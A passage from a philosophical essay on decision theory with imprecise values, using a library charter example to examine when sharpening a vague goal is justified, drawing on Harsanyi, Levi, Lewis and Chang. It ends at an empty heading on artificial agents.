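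They prove that, given standard assumptions of independence and continuity, a person who follows this rule and is even slightly indecisive must prefer flexibility everywhere. Such a person never considers a menu worse for having more items, even when they have no doubts about the menu. This is a serious problem for some people. Someone on a diet may prefer a menu without cake. Trustees who fear that their successors will sell the rare books in a bad year may want a charter that makes the sale impossible. If they follow Cautious Deferral and have even one preference gap, they cannot rank the smaller menu higher. So keeping options open is too strong as a general rule, although the trustees can still have particular reasons to keep A and B available.

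How good those reasons are depends on what later trustees will do with the options. Waiting may help if they expect to learn more about what the goal requires. But if loans and study will be just as hard to compare in ten years, waiting won't make the choice easier, and some people would rather not leave such a choice unresolved. In the original table, the vague library always follows C, so its freedom to choose A or B adds nothing to its score. The case for staying vague there is that the library scores 7 by both measures.

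## Whether every member rejects a goal from outside the set

Suppose someone proposes a charter whose goal lies outside U. The trustees might turn it down on the ground that every member of U ranks its own maximiser at least as high as any other successor. Whether this is a good reason depends on what it means for every member to reject the proposal. It could mean any of the following:

- Each member ranks the replacement below its own sharpening.
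- Some one available successor ranks above the replacement by every member.
- Each member ranks the replacement below keeping the goal vague.

Self-endorsement supports only the claim about each member's own sharpening. It does not imply that any single successor dominates the replacement, meaning that every member ranks that successor above the replacement. Nor does it imply that the vague library in particular dominates the replacement.

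### From "every" to "some"

Let r be the replacement and s_u the successor that maximises u. Self-endorsement gives u(s_u) ≥ u(r) for every member u, and the inequality is strict unless r follows a u-best policy. If every member ranks r below its own sharpening, it follows only that r is not E-admissible. If some option dominates r, then r is not maximal either. Maximality permits some options that E-admissibility forbids, so showing that r is not maximal requires further argument.

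The reverse step is sound, because every E-admissible option is maximal.

The mistake is to infer from "for every member, there is a successor that is better by that member's standard" that "there is a successor that is better by every member's standard". This is the same reversal that threatened the vague goal. It is easy to make because "the members all prefer something else" can mean either claim.

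Each member also ranks the current charter below the charter sharpened to that member. Trustees who reject an outside goal only because each member ranks it this way would therefore have to reject the goal they already have.

### Four outside charters

With U containing only u1 and u2, four of the charters discussed so far have goals outside it.

| Outside goal | Policy (u1, u2) | Does each member rank it below its own sharpening? | Does some single policy dominate it? | Does staying vague dominate it? |
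|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as little as possible | D (4, 4) | Yes | Yes, C | Yes |
| Get into the newspapers | F (9, 2) | Yes | No | No, u1 prefers F |
| Collect late fines | A (10, 0) | No, u1 ranks them equal | No | No, u1 prefers A |
| Maximise the equal-weight average | C (7, 7) | Yes | No | No, the scores are equal |

The charter to spend as little as possible is the only one that both members reject in every sense. They reject it because its policy, D, loses to C, the policy of a library that keeps its goal vague. Even here, the sharpenings do not explain the rejection, because neither dominates D. The u1-maximiser scores 0 by u2 and the u2-maximiser scores 0 by u1, while D scores 4 by both, so each member ranks D above the other member's sharpening.

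If the vague library had drifted into policy A, C would still dominate D as long as some available successor followed C. But staying vague would no longer dominate D, because it would score 0 on u2 while D would score 4.

Even if every measure in the set scores some policy higher than F, there may be no single policy that scores higher than F by all of them. F scores 9 by u1 and 2 by u2, while the maximiser of each measure scores 10 by that measure. But A scores lower than F by u2, and B, C and D all score lower than F by u1. F also scores higher than staying vague by u1.

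The late-fines library ties with the u1-maximiser because a member that scores successors only by their policies gives no higher score to a library that lends books for the readers' sake.

The equal-weight average is not a member of U, yet u1 and u2 both score its maximiser 7, while each scores the other's maximiser 0. On either measure, the other member's sharpening is the worst outcome for the library, though on u2 the late-fines library is equally bad. Whether a goal belongs to U is therefore a poor guide to how highly the other members of U score its maximiser.

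All this assumes that successors matter only through their policies. That assumption fails if the museum reads the charter before deciding whether to sue, and both members can then rank an outside goal above their own sharpenings.

### Adding lotteries

The argument can be repaired if the trustees may also choose between successors by lottery. Suppose U has finitely many members, u1 to un, and the options are finitely many successors and all lotteries over them. Suppose also that each member scores these options by expected utility. Then the following holds.

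**Weighting theorem.** An option x is undominated if and only if there are nonnegative weights w1, …, wn, not all zero, such that no available option y has a higher weighted total w1u1(y) + … + wnun(y) than x.

An option x with the highest weighted total is undominated. If some option y scored higher than x by every member, y would also have a higher weighted total, because no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

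For the other direction, suppose nothing dominates x. For each available option y, subtracting x's scores from y's gives a list of each member's gain or loss. Let G be the set of all these lists. Because lotteries are available, G is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of G stays inside it. G contains no list of only positive numbers, because the corresponding option would dominate x.

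Let P be the set of all lists made up entirely of positive numbers. P is convex too, and it has no point in common with G, so a hyperplane separates the two sets. In other words, there are weights w, not all zero, and a number c such that

w·g ≤ c for every g in G, and w·p ≥ c for every p in P,

where w·g is the weighted total w1g1 + … + wngn.

No weight can be negative, because if wi were negative, a list in P with a large enough ith entry would have a weighted total below c. The constant c can't be positive either, because P contains lists whose entries are all as close to zero as we like, so their weighted totals are too. So w·g ≤ 0 for every g in G, which means no available option has a higher weighted total than x.

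To apply the theorem to the library, give u1 the weight w and u2 the weight 1 − w. The five policies then have these weighted totals:

| A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10w | 10(1 − w) | 7 | 4 | 2 + 7w |

B is best when w is at most 0.3, C is best from 0.3 to 0.7, and A is best from 0.7 upwards. F comes closest to being best at w = 0.7, where it scores 6.9 while A and C score 7. It is never best, so some lottery must dominate it. A lottery that gives A a probability of 68 percent and C a probability of 32 percent does so:

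- By u1, it scores 0.68 × 10 + 0.32 × 7 = 9.04, compared with 9 for F.
- By u2, it scores 0.68 × 0 + 0.32 × 7 = 2.24, compared with 2 for F.

Any probability of A between 2/3 and 5/7 works, so the trustees can answer the publicity charter by saying that both measures favour drawing lots between sharpening to u1 and leaving the charter alone.

The theorem has the same form as Wald's result about picking strategies. Schervish and colleagues prove a version for beliefs, with probability functions in place of weights, and show that the dominating lottery can be built entirely from options that are each best by some function in the set. A and C fit this pattern, since each is best for some weights. Their result covers both finite and infinite menus, but it requires the set of probability functions to be closed. They give an example with a set that is not closed, where an option is not best by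 any function in the set and yet no lottery dominates it. This problem does not arise for the weights on a finite set of members.

The theorem allows zero weights, so it does not exclude options that are only weakly dominated, such as A when the library could follow A′ and open its storeroom to students. If every weight is positive, A′ has a higher total than A.

### How secure the repair is

If lotteries are available and a replacement's policy does not maximise any weighted average of the members, there is an alternative that all the members prefer to it. This rules out F and D but not the late-fines library, because A is best whenever u1 has a weight of at least 0.7. It also does not rule out the maximiser of the equal-weight average.

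The case against F, the publicity charter, depends on C, a compromise that neither of the two sharpenings follows. Suppose the trustees can no longer follow C, and must choose among A, B, F and lotteries over them. The two scores of any lottery between A and B add up to 10, while F's add up to 11, so no such lottery dominates F. F is the best of the remaining options when the weight on u1 is between 8/17 and 2/3.

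The result for F is also close. If the library with the publicity charter provided 24,000 hours of study instead of 20,000, F would score (9, 2.4) and become the best policy at a weight of 0.7. No lottery would then dominate it, even though its goal would be no more related to readers than before.

Lotteries may not be available. A town may well forbid its library to draw lots for a charter, for example. Levi considers it "the exception rather than the rule" for every mixture of the options to be available. If rational agents always had every mixture, Levi adds, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options, and economists could not infer preferences from such choices.

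The library can sometimes get the same result without chance. If it has 25 identical branches, it can follow A in 17 (68 percent) and C in the other 8 (32 percent). If scores add up across branches, the average branch scores (9.04, 2.24), and this arrangement dominates F with certainty. But this adds a new policy to the menu, and a library with a single reading room may not have that option.

Without lotteries or divisible policies, an option can be best for no weighting and still be undominated. Another example is the bet that always pays 2.35, one of six coin bets that Troffaes compares. A lottery with a 0.8 chance of the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a 0.2 chance of the bet that pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, has an expected payment of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

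Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a rule that lies between maximality and E-admissibility. It allows different probability functions to support an option against different rivals, as long as those functions are close together. Applying this idea to weights, F is nearly E-admissible, because it is at least as good as A when the weight on u1 is at most 2/3 and at least as good as C when that weight is at least 5/7, and these thresholds differ by less than 0.05. If only u1 and u2 count, however, u2 supports F against A and u1 supports F against C, and u1 and u2 are as far apart as possible.

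Jansen and colleagues also measure an option's support by the size of the set of functions that rank it best. C is best over a range of weights 0.4 wide, and A and B over ranges 0.3 wide, so C has the most support. But tripling the numbers for loans narrows C's range to about 0.31 and widens A's to about 0.56, which puts A first. The weighting theorem does not depend on units in this way, because dividing the weight on u1 by three cancels the change.

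### From policies to goals

In the weighting theorem, the assessment of a replacement depends on one policy from one menu. In the example, the late-fines library happens to choose the same policy as a library devoted to loans would. If the trustees do not know what choices their successors will face, they need to know how an outside goal ranks every lottery over outcomes.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 supplies a test, although Harsanyi was asking how a society should rank lotteries when its citizens disagree. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe it as the foundational result in a search for collective decisions that are both rational and democratic. The exact statement below comes from Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*. Suppose that each citizen i ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function ui, and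 that society ranks them by the expected value of u0. Society then ranks p at least as high as q whenever every citizen does if and only if

u0 = θ1u1 + … + θnun + γ,

where none of the weights θi is negative and γ is a constant.

We can apply the theorem with the members of U as the citizens and an outside goal v as society. Then v respects everything the members agree on if and only if it is a weighted sum of the members, plus a constant. For any other v, there are lotteries p and q such that every member ranks p at least as high as q, but v ranks q strictly higher.

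With finitely many members, this follows from another separation argument. The weighted sums of members, plus constants, form a closed convex set of utility functions. If v lies outside this set, a hyperplane separates the two. The hyperplane corresponds to a shift in probability between outcomes, from q to p, that lowers the expected value of v but not that of any member.

In the library example, we can make the members' preference strict by mixing a small chance of C into p and the same small chance of D into q. Both members then rank the new p strictly above the new q, because both prefer C to D. If the added chance is small enough, v still ranks the new q higher.

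Suppose the library can also lend every book for a single day. Readers stop coming, so this policy scores only (3, 3), but so many books are late that it doubles the fines. The late-fines library chooses this option, which C dominates. On the old menu, any fault the members could find with the late-fines charter was also a fault of the u1-maximiser. Both members therefore have an objection to the goal that appears only on some menus.

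It matters that the weights cannot be negative. Danan and colleagues point out that a weaker condition, under which society is indifferent whenever all citizens are, allows negative weights. The goal "loans minus hours of study" meets the weaker condition. It scores A at 10 and A′ at 7, so a library with this goal would keep the storeroom locked, although u2 ranks A′ higher and u1 ranks the two equally.

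The replacement may also be vague. Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to societies whose preferences are incomplete. Under their condition, and given that each member of U is a single complete ranking, a vague replacement respects all the members' agreements exactly when each of its precisifications is a weighted sum of the members. If the trustees adopted a charter that gave loans a weight between 40 and 60 percent, it would pass this test, although it includes neither u1 nor u2. Every weighting in that range ranks C first, so the charter would determine the choice of policy even though it is vague.

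### What unanimity cannot tell apart

{u1, u2} and its convex hull have the same unanimous preferences, and these don't change if we multiply a member by a positive number or add a constant to it.

Danan and colleagues credit Shapley and Baucells (1998) and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) with the theorem that a convex set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, and with a proof of how far the preferences determine that set. Two convex sets represent the same preferences if and only if they produce the same set when we multiply their functions by any non-negative numbers, add any constants, and include the limits of the resulting functions.

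These results assume a finite number of outcomes. With infinitely many, a set may not even exist. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, a standard continuity axiom guarantees that one exists when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

An argument from unanimity can therefore rule out a goal only if it stays outside the convex hull however it is rescaled and whatever constants are added. Any such goal conflicts with at least one agreement among the members on some menu, while a goal in the hull never does, even if it is not a member.

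E-admissibility distinguishes the set from its hull, because when A and B are also available, it permits C only if U contains an average that gives loans a weight from 0.3 to 0.7. If trustees would never choose C from all three but might choose it over A alone or B alone, that would show that they did not count the averages as precisifications.

Schervish and colleagues compare two convex sets of probability functions that differ by a single point on their edge. At that point, three bets have the same expected value, and it is the only point in either set where the third bet is among the best. E-admissibility therefore permits the third bet only for the set that contains the point, whereas maximality permits the same bets for both sets.

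Using this test to choose between the two rules would be circular, since it works only on people who already follow E-admissibility. If the trustees follow maximality, they will make the same choices from A, B and C whether or not the average belongs to U. To find out whether it does, one then has to ask what the goal means.

### Whether the averages belong in the set

Levi thinks the averages belong in the set. Levi's set of permissible probability functions is convex by definition, and *Hard Choices* (1986) defends a similar condition for values. Someone torn between two ways of evaluating options should not rule out possible resolutions of the conflict before examining them. A possible resolution must respect what the two evaluations agree on. By Harsanyi's theorem, the expected-utility rankings that do this are the weighted averages of the two, so all of these averages should remain permissible.

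This is persuasive for the library. If the trustees allow only u1 and u2, they have already decided that either loans or study counts for nothing, which is surprisingly definite for a vague goal. A phrase like "serve readers well" more plausibly leaves the weights open. And because Levi admits every weight, the trustees do not have to decide which units make two weights equal.

If we accept the averages, the equal-weight charter becomes a sharpening instead of a replacement. E-admissibility also permits staying vague, because the vague library's policy is best by some members of the enlarged set. The publicity charter is still outside the set, and F is still not best by any member.

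It does not follow that the trustees have found the right weights. In *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982), Levi argues that rational people and institutions may act while a conflict between their values is unresolved. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man may join without concluding that joining is best, all things considered.

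Levi applies the same idea to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining citizens' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition forbids society from adopting a chosen citizen's ranking, which would correspond to sharpening. Another forbids comparing citizens' levels of welfare, and this ban would correspond to refusing any exchange rate between loans and study. Together the conditions rule out every possible resolution, yet they require society to have a single ranking. Levi rejects that requirement. He says that society should not adopt any ranking as a basis for maximising where it has no warrant to compare welfare or to favour one group's values. In the library case, this would count against sharpening to an average as much as against sharpening to u1.

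Levi's argument for the averages is less convincing when a goal is ambiguous between two separate readings. Suppose a will leaves money "to my nephew John", and the dead man had two nephews called John. It is acceptable to read the will as meaning either one. A function that gives each reading half the weight preserves everything the two readings have in common, but it is not itself something the will could have meant, even if a judge could settle the dispute by splitting the money.

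Members can agree on more than preferences. Both readings of the will imply that exactly one person inherits, but an average of them does not. Fine's precisifications of "pink" and "red" had to respect connections of this kind. A founder's deed might require the library to have one purpose but leave unclear whether that purpose is lending or study.

Jansen and colleagues mention a parallel debate about beliefs, where some authors defend sets that are not convex. Suppose one probability function gives each of two coins a 90 percent chance of heads, another gives each a 10 percent chance, and the tosses are independent under both. Their average gives each coin a 50 percent chance of heads but gives two heads a 41 percent chance, not 25 percent, so the tosses are no longer independent. Whether to include averages therefore depends on which agreements a precisification has to preserve. Levi's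 answer seems right for a goal with several criteria and open weights, but probably not for a goal with rival readings.

### Members that also disagree about the facts

So far, every member has had the same probabilities. If each member instead consists of a utility function and its own probabilities, the argument for the convex hull no longer holds.

Suppose a school may open next to the library. One member pairs u1 with a 90 percent chance that it will, and the other pairs u2 with a 10 percent chance. Each policy's scores are the same whether or not the school opens. The trustees consider a plan to follow A if the school opens and B if it does not.

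| How the plan is judged | Plan | C |
|---|---|---|
| u1, with a 90 percent chance of a school | 9 | 7 |
| u2, with a 10 percent chance of a school | 9 | 7 |
| Equal-weight average, with a 50 percent chance | 5 | 7 |

Both members rank the plan above C, but their average ranks C higher. When the forecasts were the same, the average could not go against a unanimous preference.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989) that when two agents differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only expected-utility rankings that preserve all their shared strict preferences are the agents' own. The rankings are over acts, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world, and the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state. The theorem also requires that neither agent's utility is a positive multiple of the other's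 plus a constant, and that there are two outcomes of which both agents strictly prefer the same one.

We can derive this from Harsanyi's theorem. Choose one outcome and set its utility to zero for all three pairs. To respect the shared preferences, the value that (p, u) gives to an outcome o in a state t must be

p(t)u(o) = αp1(t)u1(o) + βp2(t)u2(o),

where neither α nor β is negative. On the left, the relative value of two outcomes is the same in every state. On the right, if α and β are both positive, it changes from state to state, because p1 and p2 differ and so do u1 and u2. The one exception would be a pair of agents with exactly opposite utilities, and the outcome they both prefer excludes it. So either α or β is zero, and the compromise is one of the original agents.

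For two members of this kind, the result comes close to what the argument against outside goals was meant to show, because every outside pair of a forecast and a utility function conflicts with some preference they share. But this applies to moderate compromises as much as to peculiar goals, and the conflict need not arise among the options the trustees actually face. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a sequel by the same three authors, finds that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if utilities may depend on the state, provided the utilities are identifiable.

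The result is awkward for Levi, who combines every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function. This "cross product rule" would add two pairs, u1 with a 10 percent chance of a school and u2 with a 90 percent chance. Under each added pair, the plan scores 1 and C scores 7, so the preference for the plan is no longer unanimous. Levi acknowledges that the objection is serious and notes that others have extended the theorem to any finite number of pairs. Levi's *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* discusses the dispute over how far an agent's doubts about facts are separate from its doubts about values.

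Levi can fairly ask why the trustees should respect such a unanimous preference. The members agree on the plan only because one includes a forecast that the library will almost certainly end up lending books, and the other a forecast that it will almost certainly end up full of desks. At least one of these forecasts is badly wrong. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". With any single forecast, the plan would score at most 10 in total across the two measures, while C scores 14.

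A successor can still respect the shared preferences if it need not use a single forecast. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies a machine that acts for two people with different beliefs and goals. The machine's policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person and at least as good for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs. To achieve this, the machine must evaluate each person's goal by that person's beliefs and shift its priorities over time towards the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If the library started with equal weights, the weight on loans would rise to 90 percent if the school opened and fall to 10 percent if it did not. The library would then carry out the plan, following A in the first case and B in the second.

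## What self-endorsement can justify

Suppose the trustees have rewritten the charter to maximise loans, and a reader who used to study in the building asks them why. They could answer that this charter scores highest on u1, the number of loans. This is true, but they could have defended the charter to collect late fines the same way.

### Why self-endorsement is cheap

Under the two conditions of the earlier proof, every utility function endorses itself, whether or not it belongs to the admissible set U. So self-endorsement cannot explain why maximising loans is a suitable goal for the library and maximising fines is not.

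If E-admissibility counted every utility function, instead of only the members of U, it would permit every policy, including D, which C dominates. This is because, for any policy, some utility function scores that policy 1 and every other policy 0. E-admissibility therefore forbids policies only because U excludes some utility functions.

The justification therefore depends on which functions have standing before the change. The founder's deed, the library's past decisions and the ordinary meaning of "serve readers well" might all give u1 and u2 that standing. If adopting a function could give it standing, a function based on late fines would also have standing once the trustees adopted it.

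Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, discusses a related challenge about beliefs. If the same evidence permits several different degrees of belief, why should we expect the permissible ones to be more accurate than the rest? One might similarly ask what is good about the members of U if they disagree about nearly everything. The question is easier to answer for goals, because the members are candidates for making this particular goal precise and so only have to fit what it already settles, such as the preference for C over D.

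### Beliefs that recommend themselves

Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, found that rules for forming beliefs can endorse themselves just as easily. An inductive method turns evidence into degrees of belief, and we can also use it to estimate how accurate various methods are, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest when no rival is more accurate by that method's own estimates. One example is a fortune-teller who looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". Lewis concludes that immodesty is "too easy to come by".

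Lewis still thinks that a good method must be immodest. If you trust a method that estimates a rival to be more accurate, you should switch to the rival. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust, though not sufficient for deserving it. Self-endorsement has a similar role for goals. It helps explain why a library that maximises loans would keep doing so, but a library that maximises fines is stable in the same way.

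Immodesty can pick out a single method and still pick a bad one. Lewis considers a family of methods due to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which add λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over k kinds of thing, to the real ones. If s_i of the s things observed so far belong to kind i, the probability that the next one does is

(s_i + λ/k)/(s + λ).

Lewis measures accuracy by average squared error and proves that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample. If everything in the sample is of one kind, it is the method with λ = 0. Suppose there are two kinds of ball, red and black, and we have seen one red ball. The method with λ = 2 gives the next ball a 2/3 probability of being red, while the method with λ = 0 makes red certain, which is absurd after one observation. Lewis responds by questioning the accuracy measure and the family of methods rather than accepting the immodest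 method.

Precise probabilities recommend themselves for a simple mathematical reason. The Brier score penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Someone whose probability of rain is p expects a forecast of q to receive the penalty

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Under a squared-error penalty, a person who gives an event probability p expects the smallest penalty from forecasting p. Someone who gives the event a probability of 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 0.3 and 0.37 for forecasting 0.7. For someone who gives it 0.7, the two expected penalties are reversed. Neither calculation shows which forecast the evidence supports.

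One can still accept both forecasts as reasonable. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, define strict immodesty as the requirement that a rational person, judging by accuracy, regard only their own belief state as rational. They note that one can accept this requirement and still hold that the same evidence permits many belief states. The requirement rules out adopting one of them while expecting another to be more accurate. Similarly, u1 and u2 can both be acceptable versions of the library's goal, although each ranks the other's maximiser below its own.

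Self-endorsement is harder to secure for sets of probabilities than for single ones. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows that no scoring rule with real-number penalties does for ranges of probability what the Brier score does for single probabilities. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) argues from symmetry, using a coin whose chance of landing heads is known only to be between 5 and 95 percent. You could adopt that whole range as your belief, or settle on 50 percent. Both states treat heads and tails alike, so each is as accurate after heads as after tails. If the range were more accurate than 50 percent after heads, it would therefore also be more accurate after tails. Schoenfield assumes that no acceptable measure makes one coherent belief state more accurate than another in every case. The range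 is therefore never more accurate than 50 percent, so an interest in accuracy cannot require it.

The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* reports a similar problem for decision rules. It considers someone whose probabilities range from 30 to 40 percent, who will face a random choice among three options, and who picks at random when a rule permits more than one. Each of six rules, including E-admissibility, maximality and maximin, ranks maximising expected utility at 35 percent above itself.

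A vague goal need not be defective just because it fails a test that each of its sharpenings passes. The failure is better explained by the account of belief that Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield give in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. A precise belief is a commitment that rules out rival commitments, while an imprecise belief is partly a lack of commitment and rules out much less. They compare two friends planning an evening. One enjoys almost anything and doesn't mind if the fussy friend chooses, but the fussy friend has good reason not to let the other choose. In their theory, a person may settle on any probability within their range without new evidence, but accuracy does not require it.

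They do object to loosening. Delia's evidence supports a probability of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets, but she would enjoy believing in it. She loosens her belief to the whole range from 0 to 1 and then settles on 0.9. If both steps were permissible, she could believe almost anything she liked. The trustees could similarly read "serve readers well" so loosely that it includes getting into the newspapers, and then adopt publicity as their only goal. This would sharpen the loosened goal but replace the original one. Permission to sharpen is therefore a weak safeguard unless something also prevents the trustees from enlarging U.

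Self-endorsement is even weaker support for a goal than self-recommendation is for a belief. Both forecasters use the same measure of accuracy, and tomorrow it will either rain or stay dry. But u1 measures success in loans and u2 measures it in hours of study, and there may be no later event that shows which was right.

### Readings and voters

A utility function does not literally prefer anything, so the sense in which u1 "endorses" a library devoted to loans depends on what the members of U are.

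On the semantic view, precisifications are ways of reading the goal. A precisification's endorsement of itself then amounts only to the claim that if "serve readers well" means lending as many books as possible, the best successor is the one that lends the most. This is true, but it doesn't support reading the goal that way. Similarly, in Fine's example, where it is unsettled whether 14 is "nice", 14 is nice if the word applies to every number above 13, but nobody would take that as a reason to draw the line at 13.

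The number of readings that favour an option doesn't matter either. Someone could distinguish ten slightly different ways of counting loans, so that ten readings favoured lending and only one favoured study, without strengthening the case for lending. A reading also isn't harmed when the library adopts a different one, so the trustees owe it no compensation, although they may owe something to the people who used the desks.

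*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* raises a related worry about moral theories. It uses a set of value functions to represent a theory that leaves some comparisons open, and warns against treating parts of such a model as real when nothing in morality corresponds to them. It compares the range of values to Chile's latitude, which is most accurately given as a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south, so it would be odd to wonder which latitude within that range is really Chile's.

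On the subagent view, which Wentworth and Lorell use in their bargaining argument, each member is more like a voter. If the library moves from C to A, the u2 subagent falls from 7 to 0. The u1 subagent's endorsement is now real support, but it comes from an interested party. A committee does not appoint a candidate just because she voted for herself, and it must also count the vote against her. So if the members are voters, the trustees have more reason to seek a bargain between them than to hand the library to one of them.

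Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, quoted in Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), describe a somewhat conflicted person as having a jury in their head, with one juror for each permissible ranking of the options. The jury is only a metaphor. A library may have real factions, such as the lending staff and the reading-room staff, but they have claims because they are people whose work is at stake, not because they are precisifications.

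The argument for sharpening can seem stronger than it is if it treats the admissible precisifications sometimes as voters and sometimes as readings of the goal. Calling each precisification's top ranking of itself an endorsement suggests a voter whose approval counts, but then the other voters' losses count too. Ignoring those losses makes sense only if the precisifications are readings, which have no approval to count.

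### What there is to find out

How bad it is to sharpen early also depends on why the goal is unsettled. Suppose the founder had a definite purpose, either loans or study, and recorded it in an unopened letter in the archive. The trustees think each purpose is equally likely and assume the scales are comparable, so that a score of 10 is worth the same under either.

| Decision | If the purpose is loans | If the purpose is study | Expected value |
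|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen to u1 now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Follow C | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Read the letter, then sharpen | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Sharpening to u1 now is a mistake. The fact that u1 ranks its own maximiser first doesn't strengthen the case for sharpening, because the trustees have already counted that maximiser's score of 10, weighted by u1's probability of one half. If they could never read the letter, they should follow C unless one of the purposes had a probability above 70 percent.

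The letter is worth up to 3 points to the trustees, the difference between 10 and 7. Less reliable evidence is worth less. If a historian identifies the purpose correctly with probability r, whichever purpose it is, acting on the historian's opinion has an expected value of 10r. If r is 80 percent, this is 8, one point better than C. If r is 60 percent, it is 6, so the trustees should ignore the opinion and follow C. They also need to consult the evidence before they sharpen the goal, because a u1-maximiser would ignore it.

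Builes and colleagues discuss a case much like Frank Jackson's three drugs. You know that one restaurant is very good, but you have no idea which of two others is amazing and which is terrible. They argue that settling on a probability can't license a risky choice that wasn't already permitted under a rule like E-admissibility, which never permits more options when the set of probabilities shrinks. This does little to help the trustees with the letter, who already have definite probabilities of one half and so must choose C over either immediate sharpening.

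These expected values depend on the common scale. Tripling the numbers for loans would again put A ahead of C, although reading the letter first is best on any scale, because it secures the best score for whichever purpose is correct. Without a common scale, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* points out, averaging two theories' scores is like averaging inches with degrees Celsius. The paper's solution is to rescale the value functions in a set only together. This preserves information about how the functions compare, which would be lost if we could rescale each one separately.

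If the goal is semantically vague, the founder had nothing more definite in mind than "serve readers well", so there is no letter to find. There is also no fact about which precisification is correct. The trustees can't learn it or assign it a probability of one half, so the values of 5 and 7 no longer apply. The trustees might still wait to see how readers' needs change, but waiting won't reveal what the phrase meant all along.

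Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, would replace imprecise beliefs with uncertainty about what to believe. We could similarly replace a vague goal with uncertainty about which goal to have, which would bring the probabilities back. This seems reasonable for someone who thinks there is a right answer about how to live, but less so for a phrase in a charter. Wang also mentions a minority view, epistemicism, on which hard choices are always hard because of ignorance. If we could never remove that ignorance, the trustees would face the table without its last row, and with equal probabilities they should follow C.

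Authority could justify sharpening a semantically vague goal. A legislature can make a vague law precise without discovering what the law meant, and a founder's deed might give trustees a similar power. An expert on libraries cannot exercise that power for them. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) makes a comparable point about forecasters with imprecise beliefs. They cannot resolve their indecision on their own without eliminating their uncertainty, so the decision-maker must tell them how to handle the indecision.

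### Commitment as a source of reasons

In the article *Hard Choices* (2017), not Levi's book of the same title, Ruth Chang argues that choices are hard because the options are *on a par*, not because we are ignorant. Such options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. In these cases, Chang writes, "we have the normative power to create will-based reasons" (closing passage, quoted in Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions*). A person can commit to one option, rather than drift into it, and thereby gain a reason for it. Applying this idea to decisions about children's medical treatment, the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities suggests that when other reasons run out, people can still deliberate and commit themselves to caring more about some of the values at stake, such as relieving suffering or supporting life.

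On this view, the trustees could commit the library to lending, and the commitment would give them a new reason to prefer A. But that reason cannot be why they chose lending over study, because it did not exist until they committed. Committing to study would have created the same kind of reason for study. The commitment better explains why the trustees should stick with lending later, when someone proposes converting half the shelves to desks.

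Commitment also has limits that self-endorsement lacks. The trustees cannot make D the better option by committing to it, because C has more loans and more study, so their reasons have not run out. A commitment to publicity also would not count as caring more about one of the values at stake, even though no other single policy beats the publicity library's policy, F, on both measures.

The library can commit to lending without sharpening to u1, just as people who commit to a career usually still care about other things. Suppose the trustees give loans 60 percent of the weight and study 40 percent. A then has a weighted total of 6 and C still has 7, so the library keeps its desks even though lending counts for more. Sharpening to u1 removes study from the goal altogether, and the trustees would need a reason to go that far.

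### Picking without a reason

Perhaps the trustees do not need a reason to pick lending over study. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), distinguish choosing an option for a reason from picking one without preferring it. A shopper who wants soup has a reason to take one of several identical tins but no reason to take any particular one, so the shopper picks. In their account, people pick when they are indifferent between the options and would rather have either than neither.

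The library's case differs from the shopper's on both counts. A penny off one tin would give the shopper a reason to take it, but a few more loans would not settle the choice between A and B. The trustees also do not prefer either sharpening to having neither, since u2 ranks A below C and u1 ranks B below C. Because C is available, they do not have to pick between A and B. They would have a reason to pick if the town were going to close the library unless it specialised, since each specialised library would beat closure on one measure and tie with it on the other.

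Some picks are also much more serious than others. Bales and colleagues describe someone who can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both, and who has no preference. Free grief counselling for the relatives of flood victims would be a small point in favour of saving the father, but it would not settle the choice. Under their principle of Competitiveness, an act is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Saving either parent is therefore permissible, and it would be cruel to demand proof that the father was the right one to save.

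A permissible act can thus be reasonable even when nothing justifies it over its rival. The trustees' choice between lending and study may be reasonable in this way, but they should not claim more than that. "This charter maximises loans, and loans are one acceptable reading of our goal" has an exact counterpart for study, so it does not favour either. To explain why they removed the desks rather than the shelves, the trustees need a reason without such a counterpart. A grant available only to lending libraries might be one. If there is no such reason, they can say only that they had the authority to decide and picked.

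### Artificial agents and hard choices

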